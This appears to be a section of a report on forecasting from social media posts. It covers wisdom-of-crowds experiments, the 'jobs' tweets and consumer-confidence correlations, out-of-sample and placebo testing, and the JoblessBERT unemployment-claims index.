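Influence can even make a group more accurate. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes an experiment, first published by Becker and colleagues in 2017, in which 1,360 people estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. They earned money for accuracy and answered each question three times. Some worked in networks of 40 and saw the average answer of their contacts between attempts. In networks where everyone had the same number of contacts, the error of the group average fell by 10 per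 cent. People who started closer to the truth changed their answers less, which moved the group average towards their answers. Groups whose members revised their answers without seeing anyone else's did not improve.

Becker also tested networks in which one randomly chosen person had far more contacts than the rest. These groups did not reliably improve, and whether they did depended on that person's first guess. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls this kind of centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. Twitter's ranked feeds, in which one account reached nearly half the users in Efstratiou and colleagues' sample, look more like this centralised design than Becker's first one.

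In a second experiment by Becker, on financial forecasts, individuals improved but the group average did not. In the first, the spread of answers shrank by 43 per cent while the error fell by only 10 per cent, so growing agreement on a platform is weak evidence of growing accuracy. Participants also gave an independent answer before seeing anyone else's, which people scrolling through Reddit rarely do. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2015) found that sharing estimates can pull people towards a group value that is itself biased. According to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, the outcome depends on how the first guesses are distributed, which may explain some of the conflicting results.

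Experiments on real platforms suggest that feeds change political attitudes only slightly. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced like-minded content for a randomly chosen part of a sample of 23,377 Facebook users for three months around the 2020 US election. Such content made up 36.2 per cent of what these users saw, against 53.7 per cent in the control group. None of eight attitude measures changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. On average, they reduced hostility between parties by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

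These results are less reassuring for a forecaster than they look. Political attitudes form over years, and an opinion about a new phone may be much easier to move. Small effects also matter more to an index than to a person. If something shifts everyone's opinion together by a typical 0.1 standard deviations from day to day, the correlation between opinions is 0.01. The Facebook experiment could not have ruled out an effect that small, yet it would make the average of 10,000 posts only as precise as the average of 99 independent opinions.

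### Correcting the index

The easiest correction is to count each account once per day or week. This helps because counting posts gives the most weight to the most active users, who on StockTwits showed more than twice as much selective following as the others. But it doesn't correct for the correlation between accounts, so ten thousand people who each repeat a friend's opinion once are still counted as ten thousand independent opinions.

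Weighting clusters deals with that directly. The forecaster groups accounts by whom they follow or which links they share, then weights each group using the formula. With a correlation of 0.05 inside each group, 1,000 accounts count as about 20 opinions and 50 accounts as about 14, so the larger group gets 1.4 times the weight of the smaller one instead of 20 times. This needs data on followers or shared links, which many forecasters cannot get, and an estimate of the correlation inside each group. If analysts choose that estimate after seeing the forecast, their own confirmation bias can influence it. Cluster weights are also wrong for many sales forecasts because people who copy one another may each still buy, as with the headphone fans.

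Madirolas and de Polavieja propose relying on the people who resist influence. A forecaster could approximate this by giving more weight to users whose feeds contain opposing views. On StockTwits, these users' opinions did less badly than those of users in one-sided feeds but were still wrong on average, so the weighting would only reduce the error.

Using changes instead of levels works well when the bias shifts slowly. The feeds of bulls and bears on StockTwits stayed different for at least 50 days after users declared their view, so much of that difference cancels in an index of weekly changes. The bias doesn't cancel when it jumps, as it may at an earnings announcement or after a change to the ranking system. A rumour that spreads among like-minded investors in a single afternoon also shows up in the daily change.

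Posts about people's own circumstances are safer than opinions when a forecast could use either. People know whether they have lost their jobs, whatever their feeds contain. Their feeds can still affect whether they mention it. One frank post about a layoff may encourage former colleagues to write their own, and an index of such posts would then rise faster than unemployment.

For share prices, relying on posts about people's own actions does less to avoid confirmation bias. Cookson and colleagues found that StockTwits users who reported a trade were two to three times as likely to follow like-minded users as people who gave the same opinion without trading. The traders' posts still record a purchase or sale, so they are more useful for forecasting trading volume than for judging a company. Trading was also heavier on days when users' feeds were more one-sided, even after allowing for how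 much the posts disagreed. A forecaster of trading volume who has data on followers could therefore use the one-sidedness of feeds as a separate input.

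## Testing the forecast against a baseline

Confirmation bias also affects the person who builds the forecast. An analyst who has spent three months on an index wants it to work. If it fails a test, they look for a bug, lengthen the averaging period or drop a noisy phrase, but they accept a good result without further checks. Each change may be reasonable, but each also gives the index another chance to pass by luck. Someone who tests twenty useless indexes, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing by accident, has a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The best-documented example of this concerns tweets containing the word "jobs".

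### The "jobs" tweets

O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010), in *From Tweets to Polls*, wanted to know whether Twitter could replace some expensive telephone polls. From a billion tweets posted in 2008 and 2009, they selected those containing "jobs". A tweet counted as positive if it contained any of about 1,600 positive words and as negative if it contained any of about 1,200 negative ones, so it could be both. Each day's index was the number of positive tweets divided by the number of negative ones. This method misclassified many tweets. For example, the positive list included the noun "will", so thousands of tweets that used it as a verb counted as positive. The researchers expected such errors to cancel out over many tweets.

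The researchers compared the index with two surveys of consumer confidence, which measure how optimistic people feel about the economy. Averaged over 30 days, the index had a correlation of 0.79 with Gallup's daily survey. Its correlation with the University of Michigan's monthly survey was 0.64 when they compared each survey with tweets from 50 days earlier. These were the best results from a range of averaging periods and time lags. With a 15-day average and no lag, the correlation with Gallup's survey was 0.73 for the word "jobs", but only 0.10 for "job" and 0.07 for "economy".

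Conrad and colleagues investigated why the match with the Michigan survey disappeared after 2011. They repeated the original comparison with tweets from a different supplier and got a correlation of 0.65, so the first calculation was sound. Then they changed the formula, which had divided the number of positive tweets by the number of negative ones. An analyst could instead subtract the negative from the positive and divide by all tweets, or divide the positive by the sum of positive and negative.

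The choice of formula can reverse the direction in which the index moves. Suppose that 30 of 100 tweets are positive and 10 are negative on Monday, and 60 of 100 are positive and 25 are negative on Tuesday. The ratio of positive to negative tweets falls from 3 to 2.4, while the difference as a share of all tweets rises from 0.20 to 0.35. The table shows how the correlation with the Michigan survey for 2008–2009 depended on the formula and on the subject of the tweets.

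| Tweets containing "jobs" | Positive ÷ negative | (Positive − negative) ÷ all | Positive ÷ (positive + negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| News and politics | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| People's own jobs | −0.23 | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Job adverts | 0.71 | −0.24 | 0.32 |

The researchers had expected news and politics to match the survey best and adverts to match it worst. With the original formula, they found the opposite. Adverts might follow consumer confidence if employers write more cheerful adverts in good times, but a real link should not turn negative when the formula changes.

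The correlation for all "jobs" tweets also varied widely from year to year. With the original settings, it was 0.21 in 2008, 0.66 in 2009, −0.03 in 2010, 0.54 in 2011, 0.02 in 2012, 0.28 in 2013 and 0.41 in the first half of 2014. If changes on Twitter had gradually weakened a real relationship, the correlation should have declined steadily. Conrad and colleagues concluded that there had probably never been a relationship.

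They also checked how often the index and the survey moved in the same direction, a measure that a shared long-term trend cannot inflate. From one day or week to the next, the two agreed about half the time, as expected by chance. From month to month, they agreed 70 per cent of the time if each month began on the 1st, but 61 per cent if it began on the 2nd. Two years contain only 23 monthly changes, and if each had an even chance of agreeing, 16 or more (70 per cent) would agree nearly 5 per cent of the time.

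Some of the same researchers had earlier proposed a plausible explanation for the match. Because people write tweets for an audience, they argued, the tone should follow what survey respondents say about the national economy more closely than what they say about their own finances. Up to 2011, the correlations were 0.84 for the national economy and 0.39 for personal finances, as the explanation predicted. After that, both were small and negative. Conrad and colleagues now include their own earlier work among the results that were probably chance, which illustrates why a plausible explanation found after a pattern is weak evidence for it.

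### Counting the choices

The "jobs" analysis allowed three formulas, three word lists, and a choice between counting tweets and counting words. Conrad and colleagues also tried averaging periods from 1 to 100 days and time lags from 100 days before the survey to 100 days after it, 201 lags in all. Together, these choices make 361,800 possible versions of one index. The count excludes the choice between "job" and "jobs" and two machine-learning tools for scoring tone, which gave correlations of 0.54 and 0.18 on the same tweets.

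Neighbouring versions give almost the same answer, so the 361,800 versions amount to fewer independent tests. That still leaves many chances for a match by luck, and smoothing makes each one more likely to succeed. A 30-day average changes slowly, so two years of daily figures contain far fewer than 730 independent observations. Consumer confidence mostly fell during 2008 and recovered in 2009, and anything else that fell and then recovered over those two years would have matched it. If the smoothed data amounted to only five independent observations, two unrelated series would have a correlation above 0.65 or below −0.65 about a quarter of the time.

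### Evidence that posts can help

Other studies have found a closer link between posts and consumer confidence. In *The Stability of Economic Correlations over Time*, Pasek, Yan and colleagues (2018) compared the tone of "jobs" tweets with answers to several survey questions. The match was closest for questions about recent changes in the national economy, rather than its current state or people's own finances. The match varied a great deal over time and seemed to appear when the economy was volatile.

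A social media index may match surveys better in turbulent times because people tweet about the economy mainly when it is changing, so posts carry a real signal that comes and goes. The match could also be chance, since surveys swing widely in those times and a wide swing is easy to match by accident. The only way to tell which explanation is right is to fix the index now and test it in the next downturn. For the same reason, a test period should include a turbulent stretch that was not used to build the index.

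Lehrer, Xie and Zeng (2021) are more positive in *Does High Frequency Social Media Data Improve Forecasts of Low Frequency Consumer Confidence Measures?* They measured the tone of tweets every hour and developed a method for combining hourly data with a monthly target in which older hours keep more of their weight. They report that Twitter data greatly improved out-of-sample forecasts of the Consumer Confidence Index, whichever forecasting method they used.

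The results in their online appendix (2019) are less uniform. One set of tests forecasts two periods ahead with ten methods. Adding the Twitter index, in the form the researchers recommend, lowered the average squared error for six methods and raised it for four, compared with a version that apparently left Twitter out. The best forecast used support vector regression, whose squared error fell from 26.1 to 13.2 with Twitter data. However, another method reached 15.2 without Twitter. Against that stronger rival, the squared error was 13 per cent lower and the RMSE about 7 per cent lower. This would still be a worthwhile gain, but the sample was small and the winner was the best of many combinations of method and data.

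In *Nowcasting and the Use of Big Data in Short-Term Macroeconomic Forecasting*, Richardson (2018) reviewed research on search, social media and payment data and concluded that these sources had relatively limited uses for forecasting the economy and had met with varying success.

A company should also check whether consumer confidence is worth forecasting. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago compared confidence surveys with growth in consumer spending over successive ten-year periods. The correlation for the Michigan survey averaged 0.69 before 2020 and then dropped close to zero. A retailer whose index followed that survey perfectly could still forecast sales poorly, so the tests below should use sales as the target.

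### Fix the choices in advance

Before comparing anything with the target, the forecaster writes a dated plan. It lists the search phrases, the method for scoring tone, the formula, the averaging period, the time lag, the bot detector and its cut-off. It also gives the baseline, the test dates and the smallest improvement that would justify the cost of the index. A retailer might decide that a 3 per cent cut in RMSE would be too small to justify buying the data.

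Some choices have to be tested on data, such as whether a 7-day or a 14-day average works better for forecasting headphone sales. The forecaster can split past data into three periods, using perhaps 2019 to 2022 to fit the equation, 2023 and 2024 to choose between settings, and 2025 and 2026 for a single final test. It helps if a colleague holds back the sales figures for the last period until the plan is complete.

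This step has failed if someone changes the plan after seeing the final result or runs the final test again. If there is a good reason to do so, such as a real bug in the code, the forecaster should report both results and say what changed between them. The forecaster should also search for bugs that make the index look good, since people are less inclined to look for those.

### Beat a strong baseline out of sample

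O'Connor and colleagues ran this test on their own data, though the result is much less well known than their correlations. For most days in the two years, they fitted an equation using only earlier data and forecast the Gallup survey 30 days ahead. Forecasts from tweets alone had a correlation of 0.775 with the actual survey. Forecasts from the survey's value 30 days earlier had a correlation of 0.804, and combining the two raised it only to 0.810.

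Correlation is also the wrong score for a forecast because it doesn't measure whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall. Forecasts that are always 10,000 claims too high can correlate perfectly with the actual numbers, but their RMSE would be 10,000.

A weak baseline can make an index look better than it is. In *Social media data reveals signal for public consumer perceptions*, Pokhriyal, Dara and colleagues (2020) used about 580,000 Reddit posts on the economy, finance and jobs, from 2008 to 2019, to estimate the Michigan survey. With both series averaged over 28 days, their model had an RMSE of 5.5 points, against 12.4 for a model that used only past survey values. They did not report the RMSE of a simpler baseline that repeats the last known survey figure. If the survey typically moves by about four points in a month, that baseline would have an RMSE of about 4 and beat the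 Reddit model.

A shop's baseline should include recent sales, sales from the same week last year and planned discounts. The forecaster should put as much effort into tuning the baseline as into tuning the social media index. In the appendix by Lehrer and colleagues, the method that performed best with Twitter data was the third worst of the ten without it, so comparing that method only with its own results without the data would have exaggerated how much Twitter helped.

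A common sign of failure is that the accuracy gained from a social media index disappears once the model includes last week's value of the variable being forecast, which means the index only repeated information the forecaster already had.

### Use only what was available on the day

A test on past data should use only information the forecaster would have had at the time. Pokhriyal and colleagues describe estimates made 28 days ahead, but their model combined 28-day-old survey figures with Reddit posts from the day it was estimating. A nowcaster waiting for a late survey can use such posts, but someone forecasting next month cannot, because those posts do not exist yet.

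Official figures pose a similar problem because agencies revise them. A forecaster in May 2020 had only Connecticut's mistaken count of claims, so a realistic test must use that count, not the correction. Deleted posts and account labels based on later behaviour can distort a test in the same way, as in the foreign-exchange study.

Language models add a newer risk. The training data of a model built in 2026 probably includes a great deal about the 2020 recession. If an analyst uses that model to rate the tone of posts from February 2020, its ratings may reflect what happened in March. A model trained before the test period avoids this problem, but it usually rates tone less accurately.

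The best safeguard against using information from the future in a test is to save each day's scores and official figures along with the posts. If accuracy drops sharply when the forecaster reruns the test on the saved copies, the original test used such information. Unusually good forecasts of sudden turning points are another reason to look for a leak.

### Check whether the gain could be luck

Suppose that the forecast with the index has a lower RMSE than the baseline over two years of tests. The usual check on whether this could be luck is the Diebold–Mariano test, named after two economists who published it in 1995. For each week, the forecaster calculates

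gain = (baseline's error)² − (error with the index)²

A positive gain means the index helped that week. The test statistic is the average gain divided by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a t-statistic, the ordinary check on whether an average differs from zero, with a standard error that stays reliable when neighbouring weeks resemble each other. The test also works with other measures of error, so a shop that loses more from empty shelves than from unsold stock can give under-forecasts more weight.

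In a hypothetical test over 104 weeks of unemployment claims, with errors measured in thousands, the baseline has an average squared error of 100 and the version with the index has 90, so the RMSE falls from 10,000 claims to about 9,500. The weekly reductions in squared error average 10, with a standard deviation of 80. The standard error is therefore 80 ÷ √104, or about 7.8, and the test statistic is 10 ÷ 7.8, or about 1.3. A useless index would do at least this well about one time in ten, and forecasters usually want a statistic of about 2.

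With the same average gain and variation, the test statistic would take 256 weeks, or nearly five years, to reach 2. For a monthly target it would take 256 months, or more than twenty years. Many businesses will never have enough data to prove that a 5 per cent improvement is real, so they should insist on a larger one or treat the index as unproven. The test takes even longer if good weeks tend to follow good weeks. If the correlation between one week's gain and the next is 0.3 and fades over later weeks, the statistic in this example drops to about 0.9.

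Software can also fail on small samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that the usual formula often produces a negative variance for forecasts several periods ahead. A variance cannot be negative, so the statistic is meaningless in those cases. Using a different formula that always gives a positive variance solves the problem.

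When the two equations differ only by the index term, the statistic also tends to be somewhat low, even for a useful index, because estimating the extra coefficient adds a little error to every forecast.

In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), Diebold objects that the test was meant for comparing forecasts, but much of the later literature uses it to compare models on past data that the analyst has set aside. Diebold thinks setting data aside protects against overfitting much less than people assume, and that simpler comparisons using all the data are more convincing for choosing between models. An analyst who keeps rerunning the test on that data until the model passes has, in effect, fitted the model to it. Forecasts saved before the outcome existed do not have this problem, so running the index privately for some months gives stronger evidence than another test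 on old data.

The forecaster should check for a low statistic and also for a gain that comes from a single week. In the example, one week with a gain of 1,040 and no net gain in the others would give the same average of 10. On a chart of the running total, this would appear as a flat line with one jump.

### Run a placebo

A placebo test repeats the whole analysis with data that should have no connection to the target. Ferg, Conrad and Gagnon-Bartsch (2021) give an example from labour economics in *A Critical Evaluation of Tracking Public Opinion with Social Media*. An earlier study had concluded that using a computer at work raised people's wages. When other economists ran the same analysis with pencils, using a pencil seemed to raise wages by a similar amount.

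Ferg and colleagues applied the idea to Donald Trump's approval rating. They collected 1,000 tweets a day containing "Trump" from January 2017 to August 2019, scored their tone, and tried every averaging period up to 45 days with every lag up to 30 days in either direction. The best correlation was 0.516. They then ran the same test on 497 other common words and symbols, and 4.6 per cent of them correlated more strongly with his approval than "Trump" did. Among the strongest were "wanted", "enough" and the number 17. They concluded that any signal was small and not obviously useful. In the best "Trump" result, approval also moved 30 days before the tweets, so the tweets would be useless for forecasting it.

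A forecaster can do the same by building a placebo index from each of a few hundred common words. Each placebo index must go through the same tuning and out-of-sample test as the real one, because otherwise the real one has had more chances to do well by luck. Suppose the headphone index cuts the RMSE by 5 per cent. If 30 of 200 placebo indexes do at least as well, the headphone index has failed the test.

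A comparison with random posts can be harder to interpret if those posts reflect the general mood. *Social media sentiment and consumer confidence* (Daas and Puts, 2014) found correlations of up to 0.9 between the tone of Dutch posts and consumer confidence. As Ferg and colleagues point out, posts containing the Dutch words for "the" or "a" matched confidence as well as posts about the economy did. Perhaps the country's mood rises and falls with confidence, in which case the match is real but the economic search terms add nothing. The match may also be a coincidence. Either way, Daas and Puts found that confidence was more likely to change first, so the posts offered little advance warning.

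### Report every version

A forecast report should include every version the analyst tried, not only the best one. Readers don't need to see all 361,800 results for the "jobs" index. Combining five averaging periods and five lags with each formula, word list and counting unit gives 450 versions, which fit in one chart. The chart ranks the versions by out-of-sample gain and marks the one in the plan. Conrad and colleagues went further and published their daily sentiment scores and survey averages, so anyone can try other settings.

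If the index is good, most reasonable versions of it should beat the baseline by about the same amount. If the chosen version does much better than similar versions, and shortening its averaging window from 14 days to 12 removes the gain, the result is probably luck.

A best setting at the edge of the range tested is also suspicious. The best result for "Trump" tweets used the longest average and the longest lag that Ferg and colleagues allowed. In the "jobs" data, the correlation was highest with averages near 100 days and tweets from about 100 days before the survey. Conrad and colleagues could think of no reason for Twitter users to be months ahead of everyone else, and would have expected a difference of days. Pokhriyal and colleagues got their best results on Reddit with no lag.

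### Repeat with and without suspected bots

The last step is to compare forecasts from the full and cleaned data, as described earlier, using the detector and cut-off already fixed in the plan. The Diebold–Mariano test can compare each forecast with the baseline and the two forecasts with each other.

If the index works only when suspected bots are left in the data, it may depend on automated posts, such as the job adverts that gave the best match in the "jobs" data under the original formula. Such an index could still be useful if the adverts follow hiring, but only while the share of automated accounts stays steady.

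If the index works only after cleaning, and only with one cut-off, the filter probably fits the data by chance. Pokhriyal and colleagues tried two kinds of cleaning on Reddit posts. They grouped posts by content and removed the groups made up of adverts, bot posts and posts in other languages. They also trained a classifier to give more weight to trustworthy users, but it was right only 67 per cent of the time and did not improve the estimates, so they left it out and reported that they had done so.

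Sometimes a forecaster cannot compare results with and without spam filtering because the supplier has already filtered the data. Topsy, which supplied Conrad and colleagues with tweets, had removed spam using an unpublished method. Anyone who buys filtered data should ask for the unfiltered version too.

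## Forecasting the labour market from posts

Job loss should be one of the easier things to forecast from posts. The US government publishes a new count of unemployment benefit claims every week, so forecasters can quickly check whether an index works, and few people gain from pretending to be out of work. But the best-known early index stopped tracking the official count after about three years, and the strongest recent results come from data that outsiders can no longer easily collect.

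### The Michigan job loss index

Antenucci and colleagues built their index from 27 search phrases about job loss and unemployment, which they grouped into ten signals. Each signal was a weekly rate per million tweets, and even the most common reached only about 54. They combined the signals using principal components analysis, which finds the weighted average that captures the most of their shared movement. The first average accounted for 43 per cent of the variation. Adding three more averages made the real-time estimates slightly worse. One of these consisted mostly of the "pink slip" signal, probably because of a footwear advert.

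Each week the researchers refitted the link between this average and initial claims, using only the data available by then. They compared the resulting predictions with the consensus, the median forecast of about 50 economists polled by Bloomberg. The index explained about 15 per cent of the variance of the consensus's errors measured against the first published count of claims, and 19 per cent against the count revised a week later. The higher figure suggests that the index picked up some job losses that the first count had missed.

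These percentages make the gain sound larger than it was. Removing 15 to 19 per cent of the variance of the errors lowers the RMSE by only 8 to 10 per cent. The researchers also measured the gain on the same weeks they used to set the index's weight, so someone forecasting at the time would probably have gained less. The previous week's index added nothing, apparently because the economists had already taken that information into account.

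The Twitter index was most useful when the official count was wrong. In September 2013 California reported 25,412 fewer unemployment claims than the week before, partly because of a computer update. The national figure dropped as a result, but the index did not. However, the index lacked the peaks that claims show every winter and summer. Antenucci and colleagues suggest that people don't tweet about losing a job they knew would end. Anyone using the index to forecast claims without seasonal adjustment therefore needs a baseline that includes the seasonal pattern.

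Conrad and colleagues reported that the match with claims broke down in mid-2014. The cause is unclear. Both series had mostly been falling since 2011, so part of the early agreement may have come from two unrelated downward trends. The phrase list stayed the same while Twitter's users and their slang changed. Weekly refitting would have helped only slowly, because it gave every past week equal weight, and after three years one new week made up less than 1 per cent of the data.

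### Word use, posting hours and searches

Proserpio, Counts and Jain (2016), in *The Psychology of Job Loss*, looked at how people write after losing a job. They found 51,158 Twitter users who had written "I got laid off" or "I lost my job", and 180,594 who had announced a new job. They measured how often each group used words from 18 categories, such as sadness, family and work, and used the monthly averages to forecast the next month's US unemployment rate. From January 2014 to April 2015, their best model had a root mean square error of 0.21 percentage points, compared with 0.40 for a baseline that used only the previous month's rate. Simple counts of the announcements did no better than the baseline.

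The gain is probably overstated. The researchers chose which word categories to keep by fitting them to data up to March 2015, which includes almost the whole test period. The baseline also looks weak. The seasonally adjusted unemployment rate seldom moved by more than 0.2 points a month at the time, so an error of 0.40 suggests that they were forecasting the unadjusted rate, which jumps every January. A baseline with no seasonal term misses that jump. Words about home and family, two of the categories in the best version, probably vary by season too. Forecasts based on random Twitter users' posts were about as good as those based on posts by people who had lost their jobs. Seasonal patterns could explain this as well as the researchers' own explanation, that unemployment affects everybody's mood.

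Forecasters can also use the timing of posts and ignore their words. Bokányi, Lábszki and Vattay (2017), in *Prediction of employment and unemployment rates from Twitter daily rhythms*, counted the tweets sent in each hour of the working day in 1,884 US counties during 2014. They treated every county as a mixture of two patterns, one busier in the daytime and the other at night. Counties with more of the daytime pattern had higher employment (a correlation of 0.46) and lower unemployment (−0.34). Because the study compares places, it doesn't establish that a county's tweets shift towards the night when its people lose their jobs. Retired people also keep irregular hours, and bots that post around the clock would make a county's employment look lower than it is.

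Search data are an obvious alternative to posts. In *Blending search queries with social media data to improve forecasts*, Li, Ahani and colleagues (2021), who worked mainly at the insurer MassMutual, combined Google searches about unemployment with counts of three Twitter terms, "unemployed", "unemployment" and "unemployment rate". The Twitter counts improved forecasts of future unemployment claims, but the original search-based method was still marginally better at nowcasting. This is a little surprising, since posts are supposed to be useful for their speed. The choice of terms may explain it, because people use all three when they discuss the news.

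Aizenman and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, got more encouraging results by training a neural network to recognise tweets about job loss. They found that the resulting indicator helped predict the official number of people moving into unemployment each month, even after accounting for weekly jobless claims. It did especially well in the pandemic recession.

### Classifying 31.5 million people's tweets

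The most thorough attempt so far is the index by Lee and colleagues, this report's running example. Lee, Tonneau and colleagues' *Supplementary Information for Can Social Media Reliably Estimate Unemployment?* contains much of the detail. Their 31.5 million users posted about 15.7 billion tweets. The researchers dropped retweets, because a retweet doesn't disclose the user's own situation. They also dropped near-identical tweets about holiday cash giveaways, which can cause false spikes, presumably because people competing for money stress how much they need it.

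To train the classifier, JoblessBERT, paid crowdworkers labelled 4,506 tweets according to whether the writer seemed to be unemployed. Thirteen rounds of active learning then added another 4,332 examples. In each round the current model helped to select further tweets for people to label, including some unlike its existing training examples. A purely random sample would have wasted labelling effort because so few tweets are about the writer's own job loss.

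The finished classifier gives each tweet a score between 0 and 1. "I am unemployed" gets 0.99 and "My brother doesn't have a job" gets 0.23. The tweet "so sad how many people are losing their jobs" gets 0.0009, which matters because such tweets become more common whenever unemployment is in the news. Compared with the list of 75 phrases, the classifier found more than twice as many disclosures and nearly 13 times as many unemployed users. The distribution of these users across the states was also much closer to the one in official unemployment statistics.

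The index always covers the past seven days, so differences between weekdays and weekends don't affect it, but a sudden change takes a week to show up fully.

### Reweighting the users

Because Twitter users were younger than the workforce, Lee and colleagues applied post-stratification, the reweighting described at the start. In a made-up example with only two age groups, the figures might look like this:

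| Group | Share of users | Share of workers | Share disclosing a job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 60% | 25% | 1.0% |
| 30 and over | 40% | 75% | 0.4% |

The raw index is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.76 per cent. Weighted by the workers' shares, it is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 0.55 per cent.

The fitted equation can correct for this gap as long as the two groups move together, so reweighting helps a forecast only when they don't. If layoffs hit only older workers and their rate doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, the reweighted index rises by 55 per cent, from 0.55 to 0.85, while the raw one rises by only 21 per cent, from 0.76 to 0.92. Lee and colleagues found that their raw indexes understated the swings in claims during the pandemic.

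The study used four age brackets, two genders, and the 50 states plus Washington, D.C., which makes 408 groups. Twitter profiles don't give age or gender, so the researchers used a deep-learning program to estimate both from the profile picture and other details. In earlier tests, the program scored 0.91 out of 1 for gender but only 0.52 for age. About a third of users had no usable picture, and the researchers assigned them an age and gender at random, in the same proportions as the other users.

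Wrong guesses undo part of the correction. If the program in the example put a fifth of each age group into the other one, the apparent rates would be about 0.91 per cent for the young and 0.56 for the old. The reweighted index would be 0.65 per cent, roughly halfway between the raw figure and the right one. Reweighting also can't fix differences within a group. If 45-year-old men in Ohio who use Twitter talk about losing a job more readily than those who don't, the researchers can't tell, because they see only the people who disclosed.

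Weighting also makes the index easier to manipulate, which matters more now than it did in 2020. In the example, one user aged 30 or over counts 4.5 times as much as one under 30. Someone who wanted to move the index would therefore give fake accounts pictures of middle-aged people, and would have even more effect by placing them in a small state where that group has few real members. A forecaster can limit this by merging small groups and capping the weight of any one account, but the correction is then less complete.

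### The equation and its results

The forecasting equation of Lee and colleagues extends the simplified one given at the start:

claims = constant + (index on each of the last seven days, each with its own weight) + (claims in earlier weeks, each with its own weight) + (weight × consensus)

The equation's inputs depend on the day. The previous week's claims are not public until Thursday morning, so before then the equation uses older ones. The consensus is added on Friday. The researchers re-estimated the weights every week using the previous four years of data, and chose the number of past weeks and the classifier's cut-off using data from before the week they were forecasting.

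They made a forecast for each of the 14 days before the official release and averaged the errors for 2020 to 2022. The table gives the reduction in RMSE compared with the baseline.

| Index added to the baseline | Without reweighting | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 75 phrases | 29.1% | 28.5% |
| JoblessBERT | 38.6% | 54.3% |

Reweighting did not improve the forecasts based on the phrase list. The list found far fewer unemployed users, so many of the 408 groups must have contained only a few, and the extra noise probably cancelled out the benefit.

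On eight of the 14 days behind the 54.3 per cent figure, the baseline had only past claims because the consensus did not exist yet, so the figure is not the margin over professional forecasters. The baseline's RMSE was 0.67 standard deviations of claims ten days before the end of the week, 0.46 once the previous week's count had arrived, and 0.43 after the consensus. The forecast with JoblessBERT was about as accurate at the start as the baseline was at the end of the week. This is perhaps the study's most useful result for a company or agency that has to act early.

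The gain shrank but did not disappear when the researchers added Google searches about unemployment to the baseline. It also persisted when people were paying little attention to the subject. The RMSE of the JoblessBERT forecast was only 15 per cent higher in the quarter of weeks with the fewest searches for "unemployment" than in the quarter with the most.

### One week in March 2020

The most striking test was the week that ended on 21 March 2020, when much of the United States closed down and claims rose from about 250,000 to 2.9 million. The forecasts, in millions of claims, were:

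| Forecast | Made on 20 March | Made on 25 March |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus model | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 75 phrases | 2.32 | 2.52 |
| JoblessBERT | 2.66 | 2.80 |

The consensus figure is the same in both columns because the model takes the economists' forecasts only once, on the Friday. By the following Wednesday, the economists had five more days of news about closures, so the second column is not a fair comparison.

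This one week strongly affects the overall result. The paper describes its jump of about 2.65 million claims as 4.1 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 650,000 claims and the baseline's RMSE of 0.43 standard deviations is about 280,000. Over the 156 test weeks, the baseline's squared errors therefore total about 12 trillion, and the single miss of 2.57 million accounts for 6.6 trillion, more than half. If the index also cut the RMSE by 54.3 per cent at that stage of the week, leaving out this one week would reduce the gain to about a third. That is still a large gain, and the index beat the baseline in all three years, but the smaller figure is a better guide for forecasting ordinary weeks.

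The forecast of 2.66 million was also made after the fact. The classifier learned from tweets posted up to the end of November 2020, which people labelled in 2021, so its training data included tweets about losing work in the pandemic. Nobody could have run it in March 2020. This problem mostly doesn't affect the phrase list, which the researchers modelled on the Michigan one from 2014 and which gave 2.32 million. The signal was clearly in the tweets that week, but it is uncertain how much of the classifier's further improvement would have been available at the time.

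The equation was based on the years 2016 to 2019, which contained no week like this one, so it is remarkable that it worked. The forecast relied on the assumption that ten times as many disclosures meant ten times as many claims, which happened to be nearly right. After the period was over, the researchers let the weights differ for the weeks from late February to the end of May 2020, when the government had greatly expanded benefits. This change came too late to help the March forecast, and forecasters in the next such shock wouldn't know the new weights either.

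### Bots and the years since

Neither the paper nor its supplement describes a filter for bots. Without one, bots would have done little harm if their share was steady, but that share may have differed between the years used for fitting and the test. The researchers collected many of the older tweets after the fact, so they probably missed accounts that Twitter had suspended in the meantime. Someone collecting posts live gets those accounts too.

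The data end in December 2022, before Twitter restricted access and before anyone could cheaply run thousands of language-model personas. The classifier uses only the text, so a persona that writes "they cut me loose. back on the market" would pass it. Lee and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, not a tool ready for use, which seems right. They also note that the period coincided with well-publicised layoffs at technology companies, which probably encouraged people to talk about losing their own jobs.

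A forecaster who wants to repeat the method on another platform will have to label new posts and fit new weights, but may not need 31.5 million users. When the researchers kept only the half of users most likely to disclose a job loss, based on their age, gender, state, activity and connections, the error rose by 13.1 per cent, compared with 44.3 per cent when they kept a random half. Using only the selected half would save a lot of money for a forecaster who pays by the post.

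### States and cities

Forecasts from posts have less competition below the national level, because Bloomberg's economists don't forecast claims for individual states. For states, the JoblessBERT forecasts were 36.2 per cent more accurate than a baseline of past claims, and 28.4 per cent more accurate than one that also used Google searches. For cities, they were 23 per cent more accurate than the baseline of past claims. Even the best city forecasts were much less accurate than the state ones, with an RMSE of 0.73 standard deviations against 0.45. City forecasts were more accurate where more people used Twitter.

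The researchers also tested the approach on ten cities, including San Antonio and Indianapolis, where official figures are rare or irregular. They applied the weights from each city's state to the city's own posts, and the errors were comparable to those for cities with weekly figures. A retail chain could use the same approach to see where its customers are losing work. However, the test covers only cities that publish some figures, and a city that publishes none might differ in ways nobody can check.

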